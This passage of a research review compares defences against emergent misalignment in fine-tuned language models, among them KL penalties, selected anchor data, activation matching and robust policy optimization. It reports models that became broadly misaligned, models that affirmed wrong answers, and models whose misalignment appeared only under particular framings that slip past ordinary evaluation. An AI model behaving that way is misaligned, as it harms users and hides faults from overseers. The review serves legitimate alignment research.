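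The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers are phrases from a supplied text, so they were probably more likely under the original model than the altered arithmetic was. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a weight of 1.

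A penalty is worth using only if it also works better than stopping training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints as models learned to write insecure code. In the seven listed runs where broad misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint before it appeared had already acquired 75% to 100% of the coding skill, or 93% on average. Kaczér and colleagues trained for one full pass over the data, so stopping earlier might have avoided some of the damage their defences prevented, without any anchor.

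### Choosing the data to mix in

Random harmless data had a cost that the 5% setting barely shows. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share to 20%, incoherent answers rose to 29.6% on average, well above the 18.1% with no defence. They therefore looked for examples that would counter misalignment in smaller amounts. They scored each harmless request and answer by

$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

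where L_al is the aligned model's average cross-entropy per token of the answer. L̄_mis is the same quantity averaged over several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned model does, so a model drifting towards misalignment should have a high loss on it. To imitate a new and unknown task, the misaligned models had never trained on the dataset under test. For insecure code, for example, they had learned bad advice on law, medicine and security.

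The small constant ε keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Without it, an answer with losses of 0.03 and 0.01 would score 2 and outrank one with losses of 0.8 and 0.5, which would score 0.6. With ε = 0.1, the scores are 0.18 and 0.5.

Misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests, so many of the top-ranked answers were refusals. Training on these made answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues removed every answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words, which improved both coherence and alignment. The filter had an even larger effect in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With 5% added data, selecting by loss gap alone left 11.3% of general answers misaligned, which was worse than the 5.2% for randomly selected data. Filtering out the refusals lowered the rate to 4.5%.

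The paper recommends the filtered selection as the best method overall, and the 7-billion-parameter results support this. For the larger model, the case is weaker:

| Data added to the 32B model's training (5%) | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 7.7 |
| Random harmless data | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Selected data, refusals removed | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Original model's own answers | 5.1 | 1.8 |

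Here the original model's own answers to random WildGuardMix prompts gave much more coherent results on all four datasets, and less misalignment than the selection on every dataset except medicine. This fits the argument of *RL's Razor* that a model changes least when it learns from answers it would already give. A next step would be to pick prompts by the loss gap and have the original model answer them. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

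The subject of the mixed-in data can matter too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which also cause emergent misalignment. Mixing in a model's descriptions of itself reduced misalignment more than mixing in generic harmless data. They tested this on one model and one dataset.

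### The same examples in both roles

Kaczér and colleagues measured the KL penalty on harmful examples and used harmless ones as mixed-in data, so their comparison changes the inputs along with the method. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, a 2025 study, removed this difference. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as anchor data for several methods. Two of the losses were

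$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}=\mathrm{CE}(\text{task})+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{anchor answers})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{CE}(\text{task})+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{anchor}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{original})\right]$$

where CE is cross-entropy. The first trains the model on the anchor answers, and the second only uses the anchor examples as the place to compare it with the original.

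They varied λ and β and plotted how well each model had learned to give bad medical advice against how aligned its answers to general questions were. Simply adding the anchor examples to the training data made the model slightly less aligned. Giving them more weight preserved alignment but weakened learning of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the two best trade-offs. Longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further, but no method eliminated the trade-off.

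In the discussion of the post, the researchers gave a likely reason for the gap between the two losses. The model had not written the anchor answers itself, so training on them taught it the patterns of that dataset. Some answers were also not very good, only better than the rejected alternative. With answers sampled from the original model, the two losses would differ mainly in the direction of the KL divergence. They said this version would be worth running, and Kaczér and colleagues' result for the original model's own answers suggests it would do well.

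The two studies disagree about ordinary mixed-in data, however. Kaczér and colleagues' 5% was roughly 300 examples, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used, and it prevented most of the broad misalignment even when other models had written the answers. The number of examples therefore can't explain the disagreement, but their variety may. WildGuardMix covers many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse safety dataset. Azarbal and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting every answer below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used a cutoff of 30.

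### Overfitting to the anchor data

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, including some about capital cities and medicine.

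The anchor data were corrections of false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and activation matching both looked promising, but gradient projection had the best result. Each method had six runs, which left wide margins of error. The subject of the anchor data also mattered, since only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject.

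A toy task shows more clearly how a model can learn the anchor examples without keeping the behaviour they represent. The Gemma model first learned to name a colour with perfect accuracy from a point's coordinates and a word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals and positive emotions. After the colours were reversed for positive emotions only, accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

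They tried to prevent this by adding examples with one word from another category. The model then answered correctly for that word, but usually not for others in its category. Using five words raised accuracy within the category and often in other categories. For random strings of letters, the category least like positive emotions, examples with a single string restored much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy recovered most slowly for negative emotions, and adding examples of them hardly helped other categories. The inputs closest to the changed behaviour thus needed the most anchor data, much as refusal training needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful requests.

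*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in full-sized models. The researchers measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could compute these distances before training and place anchor data where they are smallest, although the researchers did not test this.

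### What happens when the penalty ends

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also used a KL penalty to keep harmful training narrow. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, their explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model's parameters need to change less for it to become generally misaligned than for it to become misaligned in only one field. The general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty can make a model learn the narrow solution, but a little more training without the penalty makes the misalignment spread.

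The mathematics of a penalty makes this unsurprising. When penalised training settles, the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_{\text{task}}=-\lambda\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

If the developer now removes the penalty and continues training on the same data, the next step moves the parameters by −η∇L_task, which equals +ηλ∇KL. To first order, this raises the divergence on the anchor data by ηλ‖∇KL‖², so unless the gradients are already zero, the first step without the penalty starts to undo the penalty's protection. The same argument applies to mixed-in data, because its cross-entropy term balances the task gradient in the same way.

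*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) concludes from the research on KL penalties and selected safe data that no method fully prevents broad misalignment while keeping the narrow kind. Its own experiments vary the harmful data instead. Removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed. A comparison of anchors may therefore give different results on different harmful datasets.

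### Measuring the distance inside the model

Azarbal and colleagues' activation matching looked promising, while Kaczér and colleagues' feature-distance penalty did almost nothing. The first method measured distance on harmless corrections and the second on harmful task examples, but the penalty's weight may matter more than this difference in inputs. Even at 1.0, the largest weight Kaczér and colleagues tried, their penalty changed neither the broad misalignment nor how well the model learned the task, so it was probably too weak to affect training.

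*Safety Anchor* (2026) measures the distance only at the final hidden state, the last vector before the output probabilities. Before fine-tuning, its method stores this vector from the safe model for each of a set of prompts that the model refuses. During fine-tuning, it applies activation matching to these vectors, so the earlier layers can change as long as the final vector for each of these prompts stays the same.

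*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* combines both kinds of penalty. One penalises KL divergence from a frozen safe model, using a search for small disturbances that make the divergence large. The other penalises changes in activations, mainly in the most vulnerable layers. After fine-tuning on harmless financial data without a defence, 81% of attacks succeeded. Elastic weight consolidation lowered this only to 78.5%, whereas the combined method lowered it to 2.0%, below the 4.5% measured before fine-tuning. The combined method also improved coding accuracy from 72% to 78%, so the model could still learn the new task.

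An even narrower penalty can apply to a single direction in the activations. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model picks up an unwanted trait from training data. It penalises movement along the direction associated with that trait, but only outside a permitted band. It compares this "corridor" with a KL penalty at several weights, using malicious responses as the trait.

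| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6 | 99.9 |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
| Corridor | 6.5 | 99.9 |

The KL penalty reduced accuracy at every step, as it did for Kaczér and colleagues, while the corridor caused no measurable loss. However, the corridor requires the developer to know which trait to watch for, whereas a KL penalty also limits changes that nobody anticipated.

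### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

All these comparisons depend on the questions used to measure misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat requests answered by GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%.

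The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were now 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The harmless data had apparently taught the models when to behave well. GPT-4.1 had written the harmless answers itself, so using on-policy answers did not prevent this.

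The effect also appeared when the harmless and harmful examples had the same form. GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes (20%) contained poison and the rest were safe. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, left it with a rate of 0.41% under the Python instruction. The order of training may therefore matter, although the amount of harmless data may also have differed. Quick recoveries may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment largely because of differences in response length.

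Kaczér and colleagues asked each of their general questions in three formats and averaged the results. Averaging could hide a failure that appears in only one format, so their low scores for mixed-in data may overstate how well it works. Nobody has run the Python test on a KL penalty computed on the same harmless examples, so it is unclear whether a penalty would leave the same gap.

### Preparing the model before later fine-tuning

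A developer who releases a model's weights cannot make others use an anchor when they fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the safety training itself. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π whose reward stays high even after the worst later change within a KL budget ρ:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

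Here Q is the model after someone else's fine-tuning. The worst Q is proportional to π(y)·exp(−r(y)/τ), which is the RLHF optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. The number τ depends on the budget, and a smaller τ corresponds to a larger one. Substituting this Q turns the first term, apart from a constant, into

$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(y)/\tau}\right]$$

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary RLHF favors the second because its average reward is 0.9. With τ = 0.2, the robust objective scores the first policy at 0.8 and the second at only 0.45, because fine-tuning could easily make the rare bad responses common.

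Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. Models trained with FRPO kept higher refusal rates than models trained with GRPO. Both groups learned the new task about equally well, with mathematics scores of 56.2% and 55.5% for Mistral. Mixing the model's own new responses to 5% of the safety prompts into the later fine-tuning, a form of replay, preserved safety further.

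The clearest numbers come from a test unrelated to safety. Two models scored 73.0% on a mathematics benchmark and were then trained to write code. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on coding.

A model that still refuses harmful requests after further training might also still refuse harmless ones. The model that kept its refusals scored higher on helpfulness than the GRPO model after training on ordinary instructions, which is some evidence against this. But when the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the settings that preserved the most safety led to slightly smaller gains in helpfulness.

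### What carries over to safety training

Most of these comparisons change more than one part of the anchor:

| Comparison | Inputs | Target behaviour | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér: KL or mixed-in data | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Kaczér: random or selected data | Changed | Changed | Same |
| Kaczér: other models' or own answers | Same source | Changed | Same |
| Kaczér: KL or feature distance | Same | Same | Changed |
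| Azarbal: KL or mixed-in data | Same | Changed | Changed |

Kaczér et al. and Azarbal et al. also tried several weights for their main methods, so a single badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the largest differences. The comparison of KL with feature distance changes only the distance measure, but the feature-distance penalty was probably too weak for a fair test. Comparing other models' answers with the original model's own is more informative, and the benefit there was mainly in coherence.

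Redefined arithmetic is probably the closest parallel to refusal training, because both train the model to replace an answer it used to consider likely. A KL penalty measured on harmful requests would work against the refusals in the same way. Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest measuring it on harmless requests instead, where the developer wants to keep the original model's behaviour. Their experiments didn't test how well this prevents over-refusal, because they trained models to do something harmful or neutral and never to refuse.

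The direct comparisons were also smaller in scale than safety training at a large developer. Most used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and a few thousand training examples, and Kaczér and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices. A large developer's safety training uses far more varied data, so the anchor has to cover many more ways for the change to spread.

The test with the Python instruction is easier to adapt to refusal training. A developer could ask the trained model harmless questions with the same framing and layout as the harmful training requests, then compare the refusal rate with that for the same questions asked plainly.
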